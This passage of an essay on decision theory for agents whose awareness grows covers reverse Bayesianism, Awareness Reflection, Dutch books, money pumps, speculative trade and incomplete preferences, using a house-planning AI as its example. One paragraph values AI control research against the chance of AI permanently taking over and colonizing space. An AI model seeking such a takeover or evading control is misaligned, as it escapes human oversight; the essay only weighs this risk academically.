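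Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule to pairs of propositions for which the awareness growth is evidentially irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both propositions are impossible given the new one, or if the ratio of their credences given the new one is the same as their old ratio. An early version of the rule had only this condition, which works for the singer but not for the coin. Heads and the lion are both impossible if the coin shows Stonehenge, so their credences must stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads and the lion then get 0.4 each, and you must believe that a fair coin will probably land tails.

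After seeing Mahtani's examples, Steele and Stefánsson added a second condition. Each proposition's new probability, given that one of the old possibilities is true, must equal its old probability. With the sensible credences for the coin, the new probability of the lion given "heads or lion" is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The lion's old probability was 0.5, so the condition fails and the rule doesn't apply.

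The restricted rule has no counterexamples, but only because its conclusion follows logically from its conditions. To check those conditions, an agent must already know what its new credences should be. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule only describes when the ratios stay the same and gives no guidance on what to believe. They doubt that any general rule could give such guidance, because there is no clear line between the beliefs that awareness growth affects and those it doesn't.

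A defender of the original rule could divide the change into two steps, in which the agent first makes room for the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, then learns something else that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, since nobody tells you anything about your partner beyond the suggestion of a party. Romanovskiy accepts that the rule has exceptions but thinks it can still form part of a general procedure, because it makes the smallest change that the new awareness requires. That makes it a reasonable default, but the agent needs other knowledge to tell when to depart from it.

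### Whether the possibility was there all along

Mahtani thinks the singer and the coin differ because of attitudes you already had toward the possibilities you weren't considering. If you learned that there was another tenant, you would be mildly surprised if this was your first visit and the flat looked like communal housing, but astonished if Bob and his landlord were close friends and you knew their home well. You hadn't consciously considered another tenant in either case, so your conscious credences can't explain the difference. Mahtani suggests that you already had some attitude toward the possibility, perhaps even a credence, that would have shown in how you reacted or bet if someone had mentioned it. If so, some awareness growth may involve ordinary conditionalization. For example, something in the tone of the singing might both remind you that there could be another tenant and count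 as evidence for one.

This idea fits an AI built on a language model quite well, since the AI may have learned a lot about bankruptcies that it doesn't use until something prompts it to. The idea fits less well when nobody has the concept yet, and Mahtani allows that radically new concepts may be an exception.

De Canson goes further and treats all awareness growth as refinement. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories is given a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. On the orthodox Bayesian view, an agent that can consider a proposition must also be able to consider its negation, so this person has a third proposition, "something else", whether or not they expect to learn about new kinds of book. When they hear of short stories, they divide "something else" into "short stories" and a smaller "something else", and their credences in novels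 and poems can stay the same.

If the house-planning AI had reasoned this way, it might have started with probabilities of 0.48 for X, 0.32 for Y and 0.2 for something else. When it thought of bankruptcy, it could have split the 0.2 into 0.15 for Z and 0.05 for anything it had still missed. It could then have raised or lowered the probability of Z by conditionalizing on new evidence.

De Canson also answers the complaint that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to "something else". If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, you may have good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems, even if you have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poems. This is a good reply for familiar situations, where the agent knows something about how its lists of possibilities tend to fail.

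The account doesn't help the AI in the original example, which was certain of "X or Y" and had no third proposition to divide. De Canson sees this as part of the problem of logical omniscience, an old difficulty for Bayesianism. The theory requires agents to recognize every necessary truth and every logical relation, but the AI took "X or Y" to be necessary when it wasn't. That was already a mistake by the orthodox standard, which gives no method for recovering from it.

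### An agent that expects surprises

An agent can maximize expected utility even if it expects to discover consequences it can't yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2014) prove this in *Awareness of Unawareness*, and their theorem is the best formal evidence that expected utility maximization is compatible with unawareness.

They add a consequence called "none of the above" to the agent's list. An act can yield it only in states where something new turns up, because you can promise to hand over whatever you discover but can't keep that promise if you discover nothing. The agent chooses among lotteries over acts, and its preferences satisfy seven axioms:

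1. Ordering: its preferences are complete and transitive.
2. Continuity: no consequence is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
3. Independence, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
4. Extended indifference: it is indifferent between two lotteries that give every consequence the same chance in each state.
5. Monotonicity: if two lotteries differ only in what they yield in one state, it ranks them as it ranks those yields in general.
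6. Nontriviality: it is not indifferent between all lotteries.
7. Separability: how it ranks prizes in states where something new turns up doesn't depend on what it would get in the other states.

An agent that satisfies these axioms acts as if it has a probability for every state, a utility for every known consequence, and a single utility, u, for the unknown. A low u represents fear of the unknown, and a high u represents excitement about it.

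In Karni and Vierø's example, a patient chooses between an established medication and a new one that may have side effects nobody has thought of. Suppose the established one succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails. The new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and has an unknown effect with probability 0.1. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, then

EU(established) = 0.6

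EU(new) = 0.7 + 0.1u.

The new medication is better if u is above −1. A patient whose u is −2 would rather bet on the new medication's success than on the established one's, but would still take the established medication. An observer who saw both choices could infer that the patient had something in mind besides success and failure.

Further axioms cover what happens when the agent discovers one of the unknown consequences. The ratios between fully described states again stay the same, but the probability of more surprises can move in either direction. Explorers who find a new region of the earth have fewer left to find, while the discovery of DNA's structure suggested that there was more to learn than biologists had thought. If the house-planning AI starts with 0.48 for X, 0.32 for Y and 0.2 for none of the above, the axioms allow all of these responses to thinking of Z:

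- X 0.48, Y 0.32, Z 0.15, and 0.05 for further surprises
- X 0.42, Y 0.28, Z 0.10, and 0.20 for further surprises
- X 0.36, Y 0.24, Z 0.10, and 0.30 for further surprises.

The theorem gives the coherence argument less support than it might seem to. The ordering axiom includes completeness, so the patient must be able to compare an unknown side effect with every known outcome without knowing whether the side effect will be a mild rash or a fatal illness. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent violating the axioms will lose anything. It covers only unknown consequences, and Karni and Vierø leave unknown actions for later work.

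Other economists have derived different agents from different axioms. As Karni and Vierø explain, Asen Kochov's agent knows that its picture of the world may be incomplete and uses a set of probability functions instead of one. Simon Grant and John Quiggin's agent can't say how likely surprises are. It ranks any act that might bring a bad surprise below every act that wouldn't, so it would refuse the new medication however well it worked.

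Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, extends the theory to an agent that makes choices over many periods. This agent maximizes expected utility at each point, using its best estimate of the utility function it will have later. But it can't make a complete plan that is sure to remain the best, because a discovery may change what it wants to do. It may then abandon its plan and still maintain that the plan was right given what it was aware of at the time. So if the house-planning AI cancels an order it placed last month, that is not a sign of incoherence, though its goals may have changed.

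### Experiments with people

A few experiments have tested parts of these theories on people. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a 2021 working paper by Becker and others that found results consistent with reverse Bayesianism. This is some evidence that people tend to keep the ratios, but it doesn't show that they should in a case like the coin.

The evidence on invariant risk preferences is mixed. Karni and Vierø report that Ma and Schipper tested this axiom in 2016 and could not reject it. In the same year, Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that people's attitudes to risk changed after they had been in a situation where they didn't know all the states. Ma and Schipper suspect that these people thought there were still states they didn't know about. If so, the experiment may have measured their attitude to the unknown, which u represents, rather than their attitude to risk.

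Reverse Bayesianism is also hard to test by observing ordinary choices. According to Chakravarty and colleagues, Chambers and Hayashi showed in 2018 that the theory does not uniquely predict which available act someone will choose when they discover a new consequence.

### One path or many

Suppose never receiving the timber would cost $20,000, and a backup order would prevent this loss for $1,000. Two AIs with the same utilities both start with credences of 0.6 in X and 0.4 in Y, and both think of bankruptcy at the same moment. One gives Z a credence of 0.01, expects to lose $200 without a backup, and doesn't order one. The other gives Z a credence of 0.2, expects to lose $4,000, and orders one. Both keep the ratio of their credences in X and Y at 3 to 2, and both are coherent before and after. A third AI might reason that suppliers close to bankruptcy often deliver late, and so lower its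 credence in X relative to Y. It would also be coherent, and might well be the most accurate of the three.

An AI can therefore revise its beliefs in many coherent ways when it becomes aware of a new possibility. Evidence can make some of these revisions unreasonable. If the AIs have records of how often timber suppliers fail, they have a reason to prefer one credence in Z to another. As long as they all give Z some probability, ordinary updating on the same evidence will usually bring their credences closer together. But this depends on the evidence, which may arrive after the AIs have decided about the backup order. Even someone who knows an AI's present credences and utilities, and knows that it will always be coherent, can predict its choices only until it thinks of something new.

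Pressure to avoid losses is unlikely to single out one way for beliefs to change either. The standard Dutch book argument for conditionalization shows that an agent exposes itself to a sure loss if it plans to update in any other way. Steele and Stefánsson defend a Dutch book argument for a principle about awareness growth the agent anticipates. They don't think such an argument could support a general rule like reverse Bayesianism, because an agent can't always plan how to respond to possibilities it hasn't thought of.

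## Exploitation when the agent cannot foresee its choices

An agent can't plan for an offer it hasn't thought of, and this limits what money pumps can show. The money pumps in *Money-Pump Arguments* assume an agent that knows the whole set-up in advance, and Thornley applies the same condition to AI. If an agent doesn't know which trades are coming, or can't work out what it would do when they arrive, its losses may be due to its lack of knowledge or reasoning ability rather than a fault in its preferences.

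### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Knowing which choices are coming helps only an agent that uses the knowledge. The professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A lost $60 to the dean by treating each offer as if it were the last, which philosophers call myopic choice. They contrast it with three other methods:

- Naive choice: the agent compares the results of all the plans open to it, picks one of the best and starts on it, without asking whether it will later depart from the plan. It needs to know every plan available to it.
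- Sophisticated choice: the agent predicts what it would choose at each later point and takes those predictions into account now. It needs to know the offers and also what it will prefer when each one arrives.
- Resolute choice: the agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it would rather do something else when the time comes. It needs a plan that covers whatever happens.

When the dean asked for $20 up front to end the discussion, the professor reasoned in the sophisticated way and paid. A resolute professor could have kept contract A for free by deciding to decline every offer, but would then have had to turn down C at the end despite preferring it to A. Gustafsson rejects this method. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about, so an old plan is no reason to turn down something better. He may be right about rationality,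 but developers could still build an AI that sticks to its plans, so a forecast has to allow for that.

Now suppose the professor doesn't know that the dean will offer C at the end. The professor thinks B is the last offer and expects to refuse it, so sees no reason to pay $20 to keep A. When the dean offers C, the professor takes it. Because of this ignorance, the professor gets a contract they prefer to A without paying anything. In the original story, ignorance led the professor to pay the dean three times instead of once.

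A developer who wants an AI to lose less money has no reason to exclude losses caused by ignorance. Part of the coherence argument still holds for this developer when the agent lacks foresight, because an agent with transitive, unchanging preferences will never pay for a series of trades that takes it back to the option it started with, even if every offer surprises it. But such preferences don't protect the agent from losses caused by changes in its beliefs.

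### A ticket that loses money in every state

The house-planning AI is at first certain that its timber will arrive either on time (X) or late (Y). Suppose a bookmaker offers it a ticket that pays $1 if X or Y is true. The AI values the ticket at $1 and buys it for that price. Then it notices that the supplier could go bankrupt and never deliver (Z), and lowers its credence in "X or Y" to 0.8. The bookmaker offers $0.80 for the ticket, and the AI sells.

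| | Never buys | Buys and keeps | Buys and sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber on time (X) | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 |
| Timber late (Y) | $0 | $0 | −$0.20 |
| No timber (Z) | $0 | −$1 | −$0.20 |

The AI has lost $0.20 in every state, although it maximized expected utility at each step. It was indifferent to both trades, but if the bookmaker had sold the ticket for $0.99 and bought it back for $0.81, the AI would have strictly preferred to make each trade and still would have lost $0.18.

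An obvious objection is that this Dutch book is unfair because the bookmaker knew of a possibility that the AI didn't. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) discusses a similar objection in a puzzle where a coin toss determines whether someone called Beauty wakes once or twice, and she can't remember an earlier waking. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock described bets that make her lose for certain, but only if the bookmaker knows what day it is. A bookmaker who didn't know might sell her the second bet twice, and the scheme would fail. The paper's own Dutch book works without that knowledge, and Beauty accepts the bets even if she understands the whole game.

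The ticket scheme fails this test. To explain it to the AI beforehand, the bookmaker would have to mention that the timber might never arrive. The AI would then lower its credence and refuse to pay more than $0.80. By this standard, the loss doesn't show that anything is wrong with the AI's preferences or with the way it combines its credences.

But the bookmaker doesn't need to know about bankruptcy. It could announce on Monday that it will sell tickets for $1 that day and buy them back for $0.80 on Friday, then wait for some customers to think of a problem with the ticket. It can't lose, because a ticket never pays more than it cost. The AI could know about both offers and expect to refuse the second. Gustafsson notes a suggestion by the philosopher R. A. Briggs that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. The bookmaker does so here, but the AI failed to foresee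 its own change of mind. So the scheme does expose a fault in the AI, which was certain that its list of possibilities was complete. The axioms of expected utility theory permit that certainty.

### Deferring to a more aware self

An agent that expects surprises can do something about them in advance. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle called Awareness Reflection. If you predict that the only thing that will happen between now and some later time is that you become more aware, then your credence in any proposition now should equal the credence you expect to have then. Formally,

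Cr(A | Cr⁺) = Cr⁺(A),

where Cr⁺ on the left is the proposition that Cr⁺ will be your credence function once you are more aware. The informal case for the principle is that your later self will be just as rational and well informed as you are and will also have thought of more, so it is hard to see why you would not defer to it.

For example, suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.5 chance that its credence in the timber arriving will be 0.6 once it has thought of whatever it is missing. But even on the supposition that this happens, its credence in the timber arriving is now 0.8. The bookmaker sells it three bets, each at a price that equals its expected payoff:

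| Bet | Price | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $1 if the AI's later credence is 0.6 and the timber arrives |
| 2 | $0.40 | $0.80 if its later credence is not 0.6 |
| 3 | $0.10 | $0.20 if its later credence is 0.6 |

The AI has spent $0.90. If its later credence is not 0.6, it collects $0.80 from bet 2, for a net loss of $0.10. If its later credence is 0.6, it collects $0.20 from bet 3, and the bookmaker pays it $0.60 for a new bet in which the AI owes $1 if the timber arrives. The new bet cancels bet 1, so the AI again receives $0.80 in total and loses $0.10.

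The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a definite credence in the later opinions it might hold, and in other propositions given those opinions.
2. Nothing but its awareness will change.
3. It accepts any bet whose price is fair by its credences at the time.
4. Being open to a sure loss is a sign of irrationality.

The first premise looks doubtful because the agent can't say what it will become aware of, but Steele and Stefánsson reply that the AI can predict that it will become less confident about the timber without knowing why. The second premise excludes cases in which the agent has no reason to trust its later self, such as taking a mind-altering drug or going to an arts festival that changes its whole system of beliefs. The third treats money as equally valuable at every level of wealth, which is reasonable for small stakes. The fourth is more plausible here than it was for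 the ticket, because the AI can know all the bets in advance and the bookmaker needs to know only the AI's credences.

The losses can be large. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the most that a bookmaker can be sure of taking from a predictive model whose current probabilities differ from its expected later ones. If the model never has to risk more than it owns, the maximum is D/(1 + D) of its wealth, where D is the greatest difference between the two probabilities for any event. If D is 0.2, the maximum is one sixth. The paper cautions that such a loss doesn't show that either set of probabilities is inaccurate.

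Awareness Reflection also limits how certain an agent can be. An agent can't be certain of a claim if it thinks its credence in that claim might fall, because no credence can rise above 1 to balance the fall. If the AI assigns probability q to its credence in "X or Y" falling to 0.8, its credence now can be at most 0.8q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.2q. If q is 0.5, the limit is 0.9, and the AI would refuse to pay $1 for the ticket.

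But if the AI doesn't expect its awareness to grow, q is 0. Its credence given a more aware opinion is then undefined, because defining it would require dividing by zero, so the principle doesn't constrain the AI. The AI that lost $0.20 on the ticket was in this position, so it never violated Awareness Reflection. If it had been surprised before, that experience gave it a reason to expect more surprises, but the principle did not.

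Awareness Reflection constrains an agent only loosely, even when the agent expects surprises. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone with a credence of 0.4 in sunny weather, 0.4 in clouds and 0.2 in something else. This person expects their credences in sun and clouds to become either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal chance. The expected credences are still 0.4 and 0.4, so the person satisfies Awareness Reflection despite being certain to violate reverse Bayesianism.

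Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, examines the related principle that an agent's present credences should be a weighted average of those it might adopt later. An agent is open to a sure loss if and only if it violates this principle. But Pettigrew calls the principle "slightly toothless", because an agent can plan a bizarre response to one discovery as long as it plans an equally bizarre, opposite response to another. For example, someone who thinks a friend is equally likely to be on the political left or right could plan to think the right more likely after learning to distinguish socialists from communists, and the left more likely after learning to distinguish two kinds of conservative. The principle can rarely rule out the response an agent actually makes, taken alone, because we can nearly always imagine a response to another discovery that would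 have balanced it.

### Paying to avoid ambiguity

An agent that knows it has little evidence might be cautious and prefer options whose chances it understands, even if it can't say that the alternatives are worse on average. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that this preference, called ambiguity aversion, also makes an agent exploitable.

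Suppose someone will draw one ball from each of two urns. The known urn is half red and half black, while the unknown urn contains red and black balls in a proportion that nobody has revealed. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a $100 ticket on red from the known urn to one on red from the unknown urn, and has the same preference for tickets on black. Elga and Gustafsson show that one of these preferences must disappear or reverse if the agent learns whether the two balls match in color:

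1. If they match, the two tickets on red win in exactly the same cases, and so do the two tickets on black. The agent is therefore indifferent within each pair.
2. If they don't match, red from the known urn comes with black from the unknown urn, and vice versa. Preferring the known urn for a ticket on red is then the same as preferring the unknown urn for a ticket on black.
3. After learning that the balls don't match, the agent therefore can't prefer the known urn for both colors. There is at least one color, say red, for which it likes the unknown urn at least as much.
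4. So whatever the agent learns about the match, it will no longer prefer the known urn for a ticket on red.

The money pump starts with the agent holding a ticket on red from the known urn, with a $1 fee. The agent can raise the fee to $2 and learn nothing, or it can keep the $1 fee, learn whether the balls match, and then be able to swap its ticket for one on the unknown urn with no fee. It knows that it would swap whatever it learned, because it would then see no advantage in the known urn and would want to avoid the fee. But for now it prefers the known urn with a $2 fee to the unknown urn with no fee. (If its preference is weaker than that, smaller fees will work.) So it accepts the higher fee, although it could have kept its ticket with the $1 fee by declining both offers.

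This version works on sophisticated agents. A variant works on naive and myopic agents, who start with a slightly better ticket on the unknown urn, swap it for one on the known urn, and swap back after learning whether the balls match. A resolute agent could avoid exploitation by deciding to decline every offer. Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that inferring irrationality from exploitability would require showing that some suitable preferences avoid such losses.

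The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and stay so when it learns something. It also assumes that the agent ignores states it has ruled out, values outcomes as it did before, and is fully informed about all of this and about its choices. These assumptions suit the two-urn example, which has only four states, but they are much less suitable for an AI that is cautious because it may have missed something. To set up the same money pump, someone would have to tell the AI whether a coin toss matched the truth of "something I haven't thought of will happen". The AI would also have to know how it would rank the bets afterward, which is hard if the news might make it think of something new. The result is good evidence that caution can lead to losses when the possibilities are known, but it doesn't show that caution about unknown ones is a mistake.

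### Sticking to a plan that left something out

Resolute choice defeats these pumps, but an agent with limited awareness may have committed to a bad plan. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies this problem using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or drive on. The agent loses 10 if both drive on, 1 if only it swerves, and nothing if only the other driver swerves. The other driver can predict the agent's policy perfectly, so the agent commits to never swerving and expects the other driver to swerve.

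The agent has not considered that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. When it sees the other car keep coming, it thinks of this possibility and decides that it should have given crazy drivers a probability of, say, 0.3 from the start. With that probability, its policy of not swerving has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while swerving whenever the other car keeps coming would lose only 1. If the agent revises its policy, it swerves. But an ordinary driver who foresees this will drive straight at the agent to make it think of crazy drivers.

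The agent can avoid this exploitation by ignoring what it has just thought of, but then it will crash into any driver who really is crazy. In general, an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that looks best given everything it is now aware of. Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the agent should revise its policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit it. This seems right if crazy drivers are common enough, since the agent loses 1 when exploited and 10 in a crash.

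### Trading with someone who has thought of something else

Economists have studied a less contrived danger, in which two parties trade because each has thought of something the other has missed. According to a standard result from 1982, differences in information alone can't cause purely speculative trade between agents with a common prior (the same probabilities before they receive any private information). If it is common certainty that both are willing to trade (each is certain of it, certain that the other is certain, and so on), then both must be indifferent to trading.

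*Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) shows that when agents are unaware of some possibilities, a common prior no longer rules out speculative trade in every state. Suppose a building firm would be worth $100,000 if nothing unusual happened. The owner is aware only of a possible lawsuit, which has a 50 percent chance of costing the firm $20,000, and values the firm at $90,000. The buyer is aware of a new building method, but not the lawsuit. The method has a 50 percent chance of adding $20,000, so the buyer values the firm at $110,000. At a price of $100,000, each expects to gain $10,000. Someone aware of both possibilities would value the firm at $100,000 and expect neither side to gain.

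But Heifetz and colleagues also prove that there can't be common certainty that both sides strictly prefer to trade. In the example, both the owner and the buyer are eager to trade at $100,000. The owner thinks the buyer is indifferent at that price, having considered neither the lawsuit nor anything else unusual, and the buyer thinks the same about the owner. If each had to pay a $1 fee, each would expect the other to refuse. In *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, Meier and Schipper (2014) extend the theorem to infinitely many states and conclude that arbitrarily small transaction costs rule out this kind of speculation.

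The theorem offers limited reassurance because it relies on a common prior and on what each side is certain that the other is certain of. An AI that trades with strangers may have neither. The theorem also does not determine who loses when a trade does happen. If the lawsuit were certain, the firm would be worth $90,000 on average, and the buyer would overpay by $10,000 without violating any axiom.

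Meier and Schipper report a suggestion by Grant and Quiggin that would help the buyer. People can infer that they may be unaware of something from having been surprised before and from seeing that others are aware of different things. This may make them reluctant to speculate. A buyer who reasons this way might ask why the owner is so willing to sell.

The more aware side sometimes gains by speaking up. *Insiders Trading on Unknown Unknowns*, a preliminary draft by Schipper and Zhou (2021), models a market in which some traders are aware of factors in an asset's value that others have never considered. The aware traders tell the others about these factors when the market price would otherwise be too high or too low given the aware traders' information. An AI may therefore learn what it has missed from the people it trades with, though perhaps only when it suits them. The bookmaker with the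 ticket, for example, could have mentioned bankruptcy but would have waited until after the sale.

### Coherence, caution or a longer list

To compare these defenses, suppose the bookmaker makes the same offers to three AIs. The first is coherent but certain of "X or Y", and it loses $0.20. The second is just as unaware of bankruptcy but follows a cautious rule of never paying more than $0.70 for such a ticket or selling one for less than $0.90. It refuses both offers and loses nothing, but it also refuses to buy a ticket for $0.75 that is really worth $0.80. The third has already thought of bankruptcy and given it a credence of 0.2, so it refuses to pay $1 for the ticket but buys it at $0.75.

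In a large world, wider awareness is therefore the best defense against exploitation, if the AI can think of the missing possibility with reasonable effort and judge its probability well. Caution is the next best defense, because it works against possibilities that the AI can't identify, but it also makes the AI miss some opportunities. Coherence matters most for the choices that an agent can foresee. Bales argues that developers may gain more by improving an AI's knowledge than by making its preferences more coherent. This point is even stronger here, since more coherent preferences would not have prevented the $0.20 loss.

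Pressure to avoid losses could therefore produce AI systems that search widely and keep a margin for error but need not maximize expected utility. The cautious AI will neither buy the ticket for $0.75 nor sell it for $0.85. It may have a preferential gap between the ticket and those sums of money. If so, Elga and Gustafsson's argument doesn't apply to it, because that argument assumes complete preferences.

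## Incomplete preferences and the money pump against them

The cautious AI won't pay $0.75 for the ticket, and if it already had the ticket, it wouldn't sell it for less than $0.90. This means it isn't indifferent between the ticket and $0.75. If it were, it would sell the ticket for $0.76, because it would be getting a cent more than something it finds just as good.

Philosophers call a slight improvement to an option a sweetening and a slight worsening a souring. An agent has a preferential gap between A and B, written A ∥ B, if it prefers neither, even after a sweetening of one of them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you can't decide between them, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't help, whereas adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollar bills will break a tie between the pots.

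The sweetening test can mistake intransitive indifference for incomplete preferences. Suppose you like sweet coffee but can't taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes. You are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but you prefer three to one. Going from one lump to three is an improvement, yet you prefer neither cup to the one with two lumps. The result looks like a gap in your preferences, even though you can compare every pair of cups. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions of rationality under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness.

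An agent that has to choose between two options can pick arbitrarily, so its choice doesn't necessarily reveal a preference. For example, people who rate chatbot answers for AI companies usually have to say which of two answers is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a rater who can't compare the answers may choose differently another time, and a system that learns from the ratings will then model the rater as irrational.

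To have complete preferences, an agent needs only a method that would rank any two options put before it, even if it hasn't compared them yet. *Money-Pump Arguments* compares such an agent to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum on request. But a calculator can't give a single answer when asked to add 5 to "some number between 0 and 80", and an agent that is unaware of some possibilities has a similar problem.

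### A range of values

Consider again the house-planning AI's choice between a new design, worth 100 unless something unforeseen happens, and a standard one, worth 95. The chance of an unforeseen event is 10 percent with the new design and 2 percent with the standard one. The AI can't say what the unforeseen event would be, but it can consider how bad it might be. It could be as mild as a short delay, worth 80, or as bad as a collapse, worth 0. If the AI has no good reason to settle on one probability for each, it might consider several:

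| Chance that the event is only a short delay | New design | Standard design | New design, improved by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 92 | 93.5 | 93 |
| 50% | 94 | 93.9 | 95 |
| 75% | 96 | 94.3 | 97 |

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni calls the set of numbers in each column an unawareness-inclusive expected value. To calculate one, the agent takes four steps:

1. It lists the hypotheses it is aware of and adds the catch-all.
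2. It describes several more specific ways in which each hypothesis could turn out.
3. It gives each of these a value and considers every reasonable way of distributing probability among them.
4. It calculates the expected value of the option under each distribution.

One option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution, so the AI has to compare the designs row by row. The improved design beats the plain new one in every row, so the AI prefers it, even though the ranges 93 to 97 and 92 to 96 overlap. The standard design beats the new one in the first row and loses in the other two, so neither is better. Improving the new design by 1 doesn't change that, so the AI has a preferential gap between the standard and new designs. An improvement of more than 1.5 would close the gap.

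DiGiovanni developed this method for people who want to do as much good as possible, counting everyone who will ever live. One example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. Suppose the research lowers the chance that AI permanently takes over and colonizes space by 2 percentage points, and raises the chance that benevolent humans do so by 1 point. If the future with benevolent humans is worth 2 on DiGiovanni's scale, the research has a value of +0.0058. If it is worth only 0.2, which DiGiovanni also considers a reasonable estimate, and everything else stays the same, the value is −0.0122.

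Many people would tell the AI to use a single best estimate. If it averages the three rows, the new design is worth 94 and the standard one 93.9, so it should choose the new one. It has to choose one anyway, and the average at least uses everything in the table. The range may also be narrower than DiGiovanni thinks. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any reasonable probability function implies that efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

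DiGiovanni replies that averaging brings back the arbitrary precision that the AI was trying to avoid. If the first row gets half the weight and the other two a quarter each, the new design is worth 93.5 and the standard one 93.8, so the AI should choose the standard one. The possibilities an agent has thought of are also a poor guide to those it hasn't, because people tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* explores a middle position, in which one option can have more support than another without being better under every distribution. For instance, the new design is better in two of the three rows, though that count depends on which rows we put in the table.

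DiGiovanni accepts that everyday goals rarely raise this problem. With records of several hundred similar houses, the AI could probably narrow the range until one design was best in every row. We should therefore expect these gaps mainly where an agent has little evidence about what it might have missed.

Economists have precise descriptions of agents with gaps. In the 1980s Truman Bewley proposed a theory in which an agent has one utility function and a set P of probability distributions:

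X ≻ Y if and only if EU(X) > EU(Y) under every distribution in P.

Bewley added that the agent keeps what it has unless something else is better, which is how the cautious AI treats the ticket. In a multi-utility representation, the agent instead has one probability distribution and a set of utility functions, and it prefers X to Y only if X has higher expected utility under every function. Richard Bradley has proved a theorem that combines the two approaches, using a set of pairs that each contain a probability function and a utility function. An agent can therefore violate completeness and still base all its preferences on expected utilities.

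### A loss in every row

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang described a money pump for agents with gaps. The agent starts with A, and A⁻ is a soured version of A. Its preferences are

A ≻ A⁻ ∥ B ∥ A.

The agent can swap A for B and, if it does, can then swap B for A⁻. It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

The house-planning AI could do this by swapping the improved new design for the standard one, and then swapping the standard one for the plain new design. It would end up with 1 less in every row of the table than if it had kept the improved design, so its strategy is dominated.

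But the agent might just as well stop at B, and then the exploiter has merely traded B for A. Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing money pump and agrees that it would be a poor way to make money. He uses it to argue that the first swap is irrational:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because the agent could have kept A for free.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational, unless the fault lies in the agent's preferences or credences.
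3. The second swap isn't irrational. The agent can no longer get A, so having given it up is a sunk cost.
4. If the agent makes both swaps, the first one must therefore be irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent in fact does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent then keeps B.

It follows that an agent with gaps should be cautious. It should turn down a swap that could leave it worse off and couldn't leave it better off. This caution protects it from Chang's money pump, but Gustafsson shows how to exploit the caution itself. Let A⁻⁻ be a soured version of A⁻, and B⁻ a soured version of B. The sourings are too slight to close the gap between any version of A and any version of B. The agent has A and knows that it will get up to four offers, with the trading ending as soon as it accepts one:

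| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | B⁻ |

If the agent declines all four offers, it keeps A. It reasons backward from the fourth offer, where it might choose either A or B⁻. At the third, it could take B. Declining might lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, and couldn't lead to anything better than B, so the cautious choice is to accept. The second offer is therefore a choice between A⁻⁻ and B, which could go either way. At the first offer, the agent could take A⁻. Declining might lead to A⁻⁻, which is worse, or to B, which is no better, so it accepts and ends up with A⁻, which is worse than the A it could have kept.

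This money pump is forcing, but only if the agent is cautious in Gustafsson's sense. An agent that is certain it would keep A at the fourth offer seems to have no reason for caution. Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. To resist the argument this way, you have to deny step 3 and hold that options the agent turned down earlier can still matter. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

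### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley thinks an AI could follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. In Chang's money pump, an agent with this policy that swaps A for B will then keep B. In Gustafsson's, an agent that turns down B at the third offer can't take B⁻ at the fourth, so it keeps A. It also can't take A⁻⁻ after turning down A⁻. Declining the first offer therefore leads to A or B, and the agent has no reason to pay for A⁻.

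A resolute professor would have had to turn down contract C while preferring it to A. Thornley's policy never requires this if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it looks ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy conflicts with its preferences only if it rules out B for being worse than A and leaves C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A instead of facing two worse options.

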